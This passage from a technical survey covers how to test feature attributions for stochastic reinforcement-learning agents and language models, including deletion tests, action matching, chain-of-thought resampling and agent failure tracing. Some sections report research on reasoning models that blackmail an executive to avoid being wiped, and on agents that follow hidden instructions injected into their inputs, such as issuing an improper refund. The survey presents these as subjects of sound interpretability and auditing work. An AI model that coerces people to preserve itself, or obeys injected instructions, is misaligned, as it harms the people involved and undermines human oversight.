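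Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids both problems. For agents in a maze with a coloured signal, *Breaking Habits* (2025) computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities when the signal is purple and when it is green, averaged over 100 episodes for each square of the maze. This showed that one agent used the signal throughout the maze, so an attribution that gave the signal no credit for that agent would be suspect. The divergence becomes infinite if an action's probability falls to zero, as in the last row of the table, so the bounded distance is often easier to use.

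### Measuring success over whole episodes

Many deletion tests measure return or success, as Engelhardt and colleagues did when they hid one feature at a time. Both measures depend on the random actions taken throughout the episode.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured how much outcomes vary between runs of a robot policy with frozen weights. On four simulated tasks, they ran the policy three times from each starting scene, and the outcomes disagreed for 39 to 60 per cent of the scenes, depending on the task. The simulator was deterministic, and when they also fixed the policy's random numbers, all three runs agreed in each of the 100 scenes they tried. They computed no attributions, but their results apply to any test that compares episodes.

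In one task, hitting a block with a hammer, the robot succeeded in 54 per cent of episodes. When Sheng and colleagues simply re-ran the successful episodes, 36.8 per cent failed. An analyst who hid an irrelevant feature before re-running them would see about the same failure rate and might conclude that the feature was crucial.

Sheng and colleagues tested a program that takes over when a robot gets stuck, using plain re-runs as a control. Of the episodes that had failed, 63.5 per cent succeeded with the program and 43.2 per cent succeeded on a plain re-run, so the program accounted for only about 20 percentage points. A deletion test also needs re-runs with nothing hidden as a control.

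The analyst should also run the episodes with the feature hidden at the same time as those with it visible. When Sheng and colleagues launched the same code on the same scenes eleven times, the robot's success rate varied over a range of 14.5 points. They would have expected a range of about 9 points from sampling alone, and they didn't find the cause of the rest. Even without this extra variation, detecting a fall in the success rate from 54 to 49 per cent takes about 800 episodes in each condition.

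Fixing the random numbers, as Agrawal and colleagues did, can reduce the number of episodes needed, because hiding an irrelevant patch of the image should then change nothing. This helps less once the robot acts differently in the two episodes, because they then pass through different states. Sheng and colleagues kept the noise random in their main experiments because a deployed policy is random too.

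Agrawal and colleagues also ran the reverse of a deletion test, in which the policy sees only the top-ranked patches. With 10 per cent of the patches visible, the robot succeeded in 22.2 per cent of episodes on the Meta-World benchmark's 50 tasks, compared with 7.0 per cent when the patches were chosen at random. In the deletion test, hiding 90 per cent of the patches left success between 4 and 6 per cent whichever method had ranked them, so a test at that level can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

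Single-step and whole-episode tests can also disagree. On Meta-World, the attention-based ranking usually changed single predictions slightly more, but Agrawal and colleagues' own ranking did much more damage over whole episodes. A large change in the planned actions doesn't necessarily affect the task, and a small one can make the robot miss its target.

### The ceiling on action matching

Another family of tests uses the explanation to build a copy of the policy and counts how often the two choose the same action. If the original has probabilities $\pi(a)$ and the copy has probabilities $q(a)$, and each draws its own action, they agree with probability

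$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a).$$

Action matching gives the highest score to a copy that has lost all the original policy's randomness. If the original chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a perfect copy agrees with it only 38 per cent of the time ($0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$). A copy that always picks the most likely action agrees 50 per cent of the time. No copy can do better, because the agreement rate is a weighted average of the original's probabilities and so can't exceed the largest of them.

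If both sets of probabilities are available, the distance between them ranks the two copies correctly. It is 0 for the perfect copy and 0.5 for the copy that always picks the most likely action. If the analyst can see only the original's drawn actions, the Brier score also works. It sums the squared differences between the copy's probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the drawn action and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and the average is 0.62 for the perfect copy and 1.00 for the other.

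Switching off action sampling in the original agent raises the highest possible agreement to 100 per cent, but the test then concerns a deterministic version of the agent. Agreement can also be misleading when the agent is deterministic. Qian and colleagues built two simple copies of a DQN agent for LunarLander. A decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0 per cent of states but earned 45.6 per cent of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as their main measure, although a copy that earns nearly twice the agent's return isn't faithful either.

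### Reconstructing actions from attributions

*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to test attributions in this way. It argued that because many agents draw their actions from a distribution, an explanation has to cover the agent's full behaviour, not just the action it took.

The method finds the action that each feature's attribution favours most. The reconstruction is the action favoured by the most features near the agent. In Pac-Man, for example, the attribution for a piece of food just west of the agent should favour a move west. The agreement score is the share of states in which the reconstruction matches the network's top action.

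In a simplified Pac-Man with four possible moves, attributions from hiding one feature at a time reached 66 to 68 per cent agreement. Three gradient methods reached 27 to 30 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In games where the agent saw images, no method exceeded 46 per cent.

These scores depend on the voting rule as well as the attributions. In the image version of Pac-Man, one gradient method scored 38 per cent when every feature within a certain distance had an equal vote, and 18 per cent when the votes of more distant features counted for less. Chen and colleagues chose the distance that gave the highest agreement, which somewhat inflates the first figure.

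The score also ignores most of the distribution that the paper set out to explain. A policy with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 counts the same as one with 0.99 and 0.01. This matters for the paper's image-based agents, which were trained with an algorithm that learns stochastic policies. For one of the games these agents play, the appendix describes a comparison with the action the agent actually took. If the agent drew that action at random, even a perfect reconstruction would score below 100 per cent.

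Reconstructing all the probabilities would fix this, but it would be too easy a test for Shapley values, because the efficiency axiom makes an action's credits plus its baseline add up to its probability however the credit is divided among the features. An attribution that wrongly split the credit for Agent A's right turn equally would therefore pass, and the analyst would still have to hide or change a feature to find the error.

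### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the explanations people base on saliency maps, attributions drawn as heat maps over an image. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 had further experimental support.

To test such claims, they used versions of Atari games whose state they could change directly. Moving an object this way produces a valid screen, whereas blurring pixels can produce one that the game would never show. They trained agents with A2C and examined three claims.

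The best-known claim concerns Breakout, where agents seem to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, a tunnel elsewhere should be just as bright. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the two changes were only 0.041 to 0.274. Moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their saliency, contrary to the third claim, that the agent watched for nearby enemies.

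Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations on their own. Their results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. An agent that had memorised particular screens might respond to a tunnel on the right but ignore one on the left, and a faithful map would show that.

They chose games with deterministic rules partly because such rules make the network's choices easier to interpret. They computed their maps from the network's scores for the actions, so action sampling added no noise to the map of a given screen. But the rewards depend on the actions taken, so repeating their reward comparison with an agent that samples its actions would need the same placebo runs as a deletion test.

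### Scoring features by reward

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection to action matching in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that an explanation should identify the features an agent needs to get the same reward, because training rewards the agent for results. For example, if a car can avoid a collision by steering left by either 0.12 or 0.15, the difference doesn't matter.

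Their method learns a mask that dims parts of the image. For each state $s$, it compares the reward for the policy's usual action with the reward for its action on the masked image $\tilde s$:

$$\tilde r = -\big(R(s, \pi(s)) - R(s, \pi(\tilde s))\big)^2.$$

A penalty on the mask's size keeps the mask from leaving everything visible. The reward function has no usable gradient, so the mask itself was trained with reinforcement learning.

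Yang and colleagues then ran the policy on three Atari games, giving it only masked images. In Enduro, the average return was 2,802 with their masks and 2,755 with masks trained by action matching, compared with 1,741 for a perturbation method and 820 for a gradient method. The two trained masks also had similar returns in the other two games. Each average came from five seeds, but the paper did not report how much returns varied between them.

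The difference was clearer in a driving simulator. Action matching highlighted all three lines on the road, while reward matching mostly highlighted the white line on the right. Removing the yellow centre line hardly affected the policy's return, but removing the right-hand line reduced it sharply. Yang and colleagues concluded that the attention to the yellow line was redundant.

The yellow line was redundant for the return, but not necessarily for the actions. Without it, the masked policy matched the original actions less closely, which suggests that the line helped with fine adjustments. An attribution for the steering angle could therefore credit the line and still be faithful. Yang and colleagues accept that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do, and suggest using both approaches.

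They also ran stochastic policies deterministically. If the actions were sampled, their formula would have the same flaw as action matching. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets 0. If a mask leaves the policy unchanged, the squared difference between independently sampled rewards with and without the mask averages $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. If a mask makes the agent always choose the rewarded action, the average is 0.40, so this mask scores better even though it changes the policy. Comparing average rewards would correct this but require more samples.

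### What newer benchmarks have added

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes these tests easier to repeat by providing trained agents, recorded data and five standard measures for six games. Four of the measures test fidelity by altering important or unimportant features, and the fifth tests whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

Different tests can rank the same attribution methods differently. In LunarLander, TabularSHAP came first out of seven methods when Xiong and colleagues replaced important features with zeros and checked whether the action stayed the same. It came fifth when they added a little noise to those features and measured the change in the network's output. TabularLIME came fifth on the zero test and first on the noise test. Zero can also be a meaningful value, so replacing a feature with zero doesn't make it unknown. An angle of zero in LunarLander,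 for example, means that the lander is upright.

Five of the six agents were DQNs, which normally take their top action, so the benchmark hardly tests the effect of action sampling.

This kind of disagreement can have causes other than noise. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the selected features are enough to preserve the output, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether removing them changes it.

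Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, as the driverless vehicle example shows. Agent B turns right if it sees either a right arrow or the figure of 10 miles. If an explanation selects only the arrow, showing the agent just the arrow keeps the probability of a right turn at 1, a perfect result for sufficiency. Hiding the arrow also leaves the probability at 1, the worst possible result for comprehensiveness. Both results are exact. They differ because sufficiency tests whether the arrow is enough to produce the turn, while comprehensiveness tests whether the turn depends on it, and agent B has two redundant cues.

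Shanklin and colleagues recommend stating which inputs a test compares, how it judges each comparison and how it combines the results. When they change the input, they also keep explaining the same class. For an agent, this means tracking the probability of the same action, even if another action becomes more likely.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes randomisation checks, which compare explanations before and after the model's weights are randomised. If the explanation stays the same, it can't reflect what the model learned. However, a noisy explainer will give different explanations even when the weights don't change, so the analyst should first measure how much the explanation varies between repeated runs on the original network.

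A system whose workings are fully known would allow a more direct test. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari 2600 console so that gradient methods can run on it, and reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. Researchers can now check whether an attribution correctly traces a change on the screen back to the joystick. But the workings of the network that plays the game are still unknown, so an attribution method that passes this test on the console could still fail on an agent.

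### What to report

Beylier and colleagues point out that researchers have typically made saliency maps for a single agent and a few state-action pairs, then judged them by eye. Readers can't tell from such a map whether another draw, another state or another training run would have produced a different one.

A report should first state the target of the attribution, such as the probability of a named action, the mean action or the return. It should say whether the agent sampled its actions during the test, at what temperature, and whether it will act the same way in deployment. It should also give the number of draws or episodes for each condition, whether the conditions shared random numbers, and the result of the placebo runs. If the analyst read the action probabilities directly, the report should say so, because that comparison needs no action draws.

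The set of states matters for the reasons given earlier, so a report should give the number of states, the policy that visited them and what replaced the hidden features.

Variation between runs of the same checkpoint should be reported separately from variation between training seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured both for robot-arm policies and found that the same checkpoint scored differently when it was evaluated again. For one policy, four training seeds gave 1, 3, 4 and 7 successes out of 10. Most of the difference came from whether the arm started moving, which the success rates alone wouldn't have shown.

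Too few seeds can also reverse a comparison. In *Why2Speak*, three training runs with a reward for faithfulness gave dependence scores of 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Their average is higher than that of the three accuracy runs in the previous section, but comparing only the third seed of each would have given the opposite result. With several seeds and checkpoints, researchers can use the nested design from the previous section to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation.

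A complete statement for a driverless vehicle could be as short as this made-up example: "We explain the probability of braking at temperature 1, read directly from the network. We hid the top two of eight features in 2,000 states from 500 episodes, replacing them with values from other visited states. We tested the final checkpoint from each of five training seeds and report each seed separately. To measure the effect on collisions, we ran 800 episodes with the features hidden, 800 with them visible, and 800 placebo runs."

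## Language models that sample their answers

A language model is a stochastic policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and its action is the next token. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this policy as the same softmax that other agents use for discrete actions, with each token's score divided by a temperature $T$.

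On one physics question, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the digit 9 a probability of 54 per cent and the digit 8 29 per cent, so 9 was 1.9 times as likely. Dividing the scores by the temperature $T$ raises this ratio to the power $1/T$. At $T = 0.5$, 9 would be about 3.5 times as likely as 8, and at $T = 0.2$ about 22 times.

At temperature 0, a language model always picks its most likely token, which should make it deterministic. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the output of models running on a provider's servers can still vary, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together. Some recent models don't let users set the temperature. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did reproduce its output exactly.

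When the model works without tools, all the randomness comes from sampling its tokens. Each sampled token is added to the text to form the next state, and every later token depends on it.

### How one token can change the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how much a single token can affect the text that follows. At each token in an answer written by GPT-3.5, they substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5 per cent and had the model finish the text 30 times for each one.

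In one question, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. Before token 34, continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and after that almost every continuation ended with that wrong answer. If the model had sampled "Robin" instead, the final answers would have been completely different.

They found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 63 per cent of answers to a letter-joining puzzle and 43 per cent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in none of the answers about coin flips. Even if each token has only a 1 per cent chance of diverting the answer, a 200-token answer has just a 13 per cent chance of avoiding every fork. For real answers, the average estimate of this chance ranged from 13 per cent for MMLU to 33 per cent for a set of maths word problems.

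Probabilities estimated from thirty continuations are noisy, with a standard error of 0.09 for an answer whose true probability is 0.5. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore generated 1.77 billion tokens with two small models on 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of continuations from each position, the probabilities of the final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed sharply at a few forks. Most of the smaller jumps in earlier data were sampling noise.

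### One prompt, two attributions

Suppose a prompt asks for the British head of state and includes a line giving today's date, which is in 2024. The model first writes the year and then the name. When the prompt includes the date line, the model writes 2024 with probability 0.9 and 2021 with probability 0.1. Without the line, each year has probability 0.5. The model always names King Charles after writing 2024 and Queen Elizabeth after writing 2021.

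The table shows the date line's credit for each answer under three possible targets. Each credit is the value with the line minus the value without it.

| Sampled answer | Log-probability of the whole answer | Log-probability of the name, given the year | Share of new answers that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, King Charles | +0.59 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 2021, Queen Elizabeth | −1.61 | 0 | −0.4 |

Both rows use the same prompt and network, but the sign of the credit depends on which answer was sampled. In the middle column, the line gets no credit for either answer because the year is already in the text and determines the name.

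Averaging the first column over the answers the model would give yields $0.9 \times 0.59 - 0.1 \times 1.61 = 0.37$. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers with and without the line. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the line doesn't change the distribution. The average gradient of the log-probability, by contrast, is always zero.

### Explaining a fixed answer

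Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, hold the sampled answer fixed and explain its probability. Their method removes random sets of sentences from the documents in the prompt. For each set, it computes the probability of the original answer $R$:

$$f(v) = p\big(R \mid \text{context with only the sentences in } v,\ \text{question}\big).$$

It then fits a linear model to $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its attribution. The exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability, so $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$ is almost the same as the log-probability.

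The method needs little compute because the model only scores existing text, which takes one pass per set. In one example, 32 passes were enough for a context of 98 sentences, since only a few sentences mattered. Scoring a fixed answer also adds no noise from token sampling, although the choice of sets is still random.

In tests of two models on question answering and summarization, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient and similarity methods at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. When an attacker had placed hidden instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

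The explanation of a fixed answer depends on the answer's exact wording. If removing a sentence makes the model state the same fact in different words, the probability of the original wording falls and the sentence gets credit. ContextCite can also explain one statement at a time, given the text before it, which can hide influence as in the middle column of the table. The analyst needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

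### Regenerating the answer

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) requires only the text the model generates. The method removes parts of the prompt, generates a new answer and measures how similar its words are to those of the original answer, with rarer words counting for more. The score for a part of the prompt is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent. If the analyst uses every subset of the parts, all subsets have equal weight and the score is the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights subsets differently.

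Regeneration is much slower than scoring. A 200-token answer takes 200 passes in sequence, and a prompt with ten parts has 1,024 subsets. The new answers are also random, so an irrelevant word can appear to matter, as with any attribution estimated from sampled actions. The original answer is itself a random sample, and the last column of the table shows that it can determine the sign of the credit. Word overlap can also miss differences in meaning. For example, it rates "Charles is the king" and "Charles is not the king" as very similar.

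Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. On average, it scored the original words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. Scores assigned at random should show no difference on average, but they gave one of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's margin could be noise or an artefact of the test.

Random answers can also break the efficiency axiom. In the Shapley formula, the value of each partial prompt appears with a plus sign in some features' credits and a minus sign in others, and these terms normally cancel. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that they may not cancel if the model generates a new answer each time. Storing one answer per partial prompt and reusing it restores the axiom, and with ten features it cuts the number of answers from 10,240 to 1,024. But a single stored answer makes the model look less random than it is, and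 an unusual one distorts the credit of every feature. Averaging several answers per partial prompt brings the credits closer to those for the expected similarity, but requires several times as many answers.

Sampling settings can also affect how well attribution methods score. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 0.9, along with other settings, over three seeds. The quality scores of its own method, which measures shifts in the predicted distribution, changed by less than 1 per cent, while those of several other methods varied markedly. HETA's stable scores don't show that two sampled answers would get the same explanation, because an average score can stay the same even if the attributions for individual answers change.

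### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this chain can contain thousands of randomly sampled tokens. Researchers therefore often attribute the answer to sentences in the chain instead of words in the prompt.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut the chain at a sentence and generate the rest 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. Without it, the model writes a replacement, and they keep only the runs in which the replacement has a different meaning. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

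$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ replaced})\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ kept})\,\big].$$

They applied this method to 20 reasoning chains that a 14-billion-parameter model produced at a temperature of 0.6, on ten maths problems it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence, and routine calculations had less.

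In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. Keeping this sentence sharply raised the share of runs that reached the correct answer, 19. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, missed the sentence's importance because the model hadn't yet done the calculation at that point.

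In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with the further problem that a model may express the same idea again a few sentences later. They kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, and counted the attempts. They studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence at a temperature of 0.7.

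Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003. Two sets of 100 runs with an evenly split outcome would differ by about 0.01 by chance. Sentences that planned the blackmail had much larger effects. Part of that difference may come from the method, because runs that end in blackmail usually contain a plan for it, so keeping only runs without such a plan removes most of the blackmail.

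Macar and colleagues also inserted handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains, and compared their effects with those of sentences the model had generated at that point. The sentences generated at that point changed the final decision much more, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The text is the whole state, so identical words would have the same effect whoever wrote them. The difference must come from which sentences the researchers inserted, and the handwritten ones often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning.

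Another of their experiments shows that a prompt can influence the answer through the chain. They gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the start of each chain into a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. An attribution that explained only the final answer, given the full chain, would therefore miss much of the hint's effect.

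This sampling takes a lot of computation. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of one such chain would take around 30 million tokens if the continuations averaged about half the chain's length. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues reduce the computation by pooling results from neighbouring positions between forks. With pooling, 30 continuations per position were about as accurate as 100 in one setup, but at the largest forks pooling was slightly worse than using the raw data.

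In a study of résumé screening, Macar and colleagues spread their computation across many chains of thought. They generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, continued each chain only once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. This shows what tends to influence the model's decision. For example, sentences calling a candidate overqualified made an interview less likely. The method can't explain any single chain precisely.

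Keeping the chain of thought fixed requires less computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) measures how each step affects the log-probability of the text that follows it, and the number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Its attributions were more faithful than those of alternative methods on five datasets and four reasoning models. Like ContextCite, the method explains the text the model wrote, but not what it might have written instead.

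### Agents that use tools

When a language model uses tools, the state also includes their outputs, and one bad decision can have consequences several steps later. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing hidden instructions and issues a refund it shouldn't. The step that calls the refund tool only carries out a decision from an earlier step. To find that decision, Shah's method redraws one step from the same policy, runs the agent to the end many times, and measures how often it still fails.

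Redrawing a step also redraws every later one. Suppose a run with three steps failed, and only step 2 matters, going wrong 30 per cent of the time. Redrawing step 1 lowers the failure rate from 100 to 30 per cent, but only because the agent then redraws step 2 as well. Redrawing step 2 has the same effect, and redrawing step 3 has none. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step with a statistically clear effect, which is step 2. However, this rule depends on the number of runs. With enough runs, the effect of redrawing the final step would be statistically clear even if it prevented only one failure in a hundred, and the rule would attribute the failure to that step instead.

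When a failure requires two bad steps, Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame among the steps. In a simulated case, the two responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step received about zero, so the sum was close to the exact total of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on simulated cases with known causes, and the demonstrations used mock tools. Rerunning an agent with real tools could repeat an action such as issuing a refund.

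*AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates how much each tool contributes to an agent's answer. It reruns the agent with different sets of tools and compares the new answers with the original one, so the credits again depend on the original answer. For eight tools, it needs about 130 runs instead of the 256 required to try every set.

*TRACER* (2026) predicts how an agent's later costs would change if the agent kept a tool's full output instead of a shortened version. It reduces noise by using the same random seeds for both runs in a comparison. With three shared seeds per comparison, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured changes and got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. Shared seeds probably help less once the two runs contain different text, because the same random number can then select unrelated tokens.

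*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) instead keeps a recorded run fixed and traces an action back to the earlier step it came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the correct step first in 60 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 57 per cent.

### Opposite verdicts from identical settings

Training is also random, so feature attributions can differ between training runs. BehaviorTrace, a set of tests released in October 2026, checks whether attribution methods can find the training examples that taught a model a behaviour. These methods attribute behaviour to training data rather than input features, so the tests are relevant to differences between runs only by analogy.

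*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model trained on a few supervised examples and then with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates several answers, or rollouts, to each prompt and compares their rewards. Early in training, some rollouts containing QZXBT earned a bonus. Three runs that differed only in their random seed produced QZXBT on 20, 8 and 14 of 20 test prompts.

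Nautiyal then tested whether two scores based on a rollout's gradient could detect the behaviour in that rollout. One compared the gradient's direction with that of the gradient for producing QZXBT. The other used only the gradient's size, which isn't specific to any behaviour. The table gives the probability that each score ranks a rollout with the behaviour above one without it from the same group, after correcting for the text's fluency. Guessing would give 0.5, and the brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

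| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 (0.42 to 0.57) | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.79) |
| 1 | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.62) |
| 2 | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.79) |

Direction worked for seed 1 but not for seed 0, and size worked for seed 0 but not for seed 1. A researcher with only one of these runs could have reached either conclusion with apparent confidence, depending on the seed.

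Sampling alone could also change whether a result was significant. With a new batch of rollouts from the same seed 1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.62, which was significantly better than guessing, to 0.53, which was not. The two scores are not very far apart given the width of their confidence intervals. The interval from the first batch covered only the variation among rollouts in that batch.

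Nautiyal did find alignment for all three seeds when looking only at the gradient for the QZXBT tokens. That gradient's cosine similarities with a target built from real responses containing the word were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. The direction did not show reliably in the gradient for a whole response because those few tokens made up too small a part of it.

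## Whether a policy that never settles can have a faithful explanation

A policy that never settles still has definite weights at every moment, and those weights determine its response to any input. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the policy at a given moment. Constant change limits how long that explanation stays accurate and makes averages over time hard to interpret. But some problems with attributions would remain even if the policy stopped changing.

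### Exact explanations that expire

Beechey and colleagues point out that SVERL works for any policy, whether or not it is optimal and however it arose, so it can explain a checkpoint from the middle of training. The resulting attributions stay true of that checkpoint, even if they no longer describe the current agent once its policy has changed.

Its lifetime is the number of updates until its error reaches a set limit. If $\phi_i(t)$ is the credit of feature $i$ after update $t$, for a fixed state, target and set of background data, then

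$$L_\varepsilon(t) = \min\big\{k \ge 1 : \max_i |\phi_i(t+k) - \phi_i(t)| \ge \varepsilon\big\}.$$

The right limit $\varepsilon$ depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone checking that a vehicle responds mainly to the gap ahead can accept a larger error than someone comparing two features with nearly equal credits.

If no update moves any coalition value by more than $e$, each credit moves by at most $2e$ per update, so the lifetime is at least $\varepsilon/(2e)$. For $e = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the lifetime is at least 25 updates. The actual lifetime also depends on whether the changes add up. A credit that rises by 0.001 at every update reaches the limit of 0.05 after 50 updates. If it moves up or down by 0.001 at random, it takes 2,500 updates on average, because most of the moves cancel. To estimate a lifetime, an analyst should therefore compare checkpoints at several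 spacings, such as 1, 10 and 100 updates.

An explanation of the top action can quickly become outdated. Each DoubleDQN update switched the top action in about 9 per cent of states. If every state were equally likely to switch, an explanation would stay current for 11 updates on average, or about three seconds of play. It would last longer in states where one action is clearly best. Nobody appears to have measured how long these explanations last in trained agents.

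An explanation may also be out of date by the time it is computed, because the policy has kept changing. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, training an explainer from scratch took nearly two million updates even for a fixed agent.

Some targets also require the analyst to assume that learning has stopped. SVERL fills in hidden features according to how often an agent with this policy visits each state. A policy that lasts a fraction of a second doesn't run long enough to measure those frequencies, so the analyst has to freeze the weights and run the frozen agent. The expected return requires the same assumption, since it is the return the agent would get if it learned nothing more. Gradient attributions for action probabilities avoid this because they need only the weights and the current state.

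Even if an agent's policy never stops changing, its learning algorithm is fixed, so its action is a fixed function of its starting weights, its random numbers and everything it has experienced. An analyst could in principle explain that function, but the explanation would attribute much of the action to past experiences instead of the features of the current state.

### Attributions for bad policies

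Bezold and colleagues argue that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. Their example is the compressor controller that had barely begun training, where SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the air pressure. They call this ranking incorrect, but whether it is depends on what the early network computed. Suppose its output was 0.4 times the compressor level plus 0.1 times the pressure, with both inputs on the same scale. A faithful explanation would then rank the level first, even though ranking the pressure first would seem more plausible.

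Varying each input in turn would have shown which one changed the early network's output more. Bezold and colleagues ran such tests on their trained controllers, but they report only SHAP values for the early network.

There is still good reason to distrust early attributions, because they may largely reflect the network's random starting weights. If so, they reveal little about compressed air or about the controller that training will eventually produce, and a different seed could give a different ranking. This matters to an engineer who wants to learn about the task, but a developer who wants to know why a controller performs badly needs a faithful account of that controller. Early attributions can also reveal progress before the score improves, as they did for Beylier and colleagues' Breakout agents.

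Bezold and colleagues also want the policy to be plausible before anyone relies on its attributions. That condition is riskier than requiring good performance, which an analyst can measure separately. An analyst who dismisses every odd attribution as a sign of poor training will never discover that a successful policy relies on the wrong feature.

A policy's competence can affect the faithfulness of its explanation if the characteristic function depends on training a new agent, for example one that never sees the hidden feature. Beechey and colleagues reject this approach partly because the new agent solves a different problem. If the original policy was poor, the new agent may behave nothing like the original would with the feature hidden. The credit assigned to each feature would then reflect the task as well as the policy.

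### What an average describes

Another response to constant change is to explain the agent's average behaviour. By SVERL's linearity axiom, an agent that at each decision follows policy $\pi$ with probability $\alpha$ and policy $\omega$ otherwise should get the same mix of their credits. This works if the analyst uses the same state distribution $p$ for both policies and for the mixture:

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\big[\alpha\,\pi(a \mid s') + (1-\alpha)\,\omega(a \mid s')\big] = \alpha\,\tilde\pi_s^a(C) + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\omega_s^a(C).$$

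But SVERL's own definition uses the states that each policy visits, and these generally differ.

Suppose two versions of the driverless vehicle both turn right at the first junction. At the second, where the sign points left, the careful version always obeys. The careless version turns right 90 per cent of the time, which takes it around the block and back to the same sign. A mixed vehicle tosses a coin at each junction to decide which version to follow. The last two columns show how much credit each of the first sign's two features gets for the right turn there.

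| Vehicle | Wrong turns at second junction | Share of visits to first junction | Credit, own visits | Credit, equal visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Careless | 90% | 9% | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Mixed | 45% | 35% | 0.177 | 0.138 |
| Average of careful and careless | – | – | 0.148 | 0.138 |

The average credit equals the mixed vehicle's credit when the background data contains both junctions equally often, but it is 17 per cent too low when each vehicle supplies its own background states.

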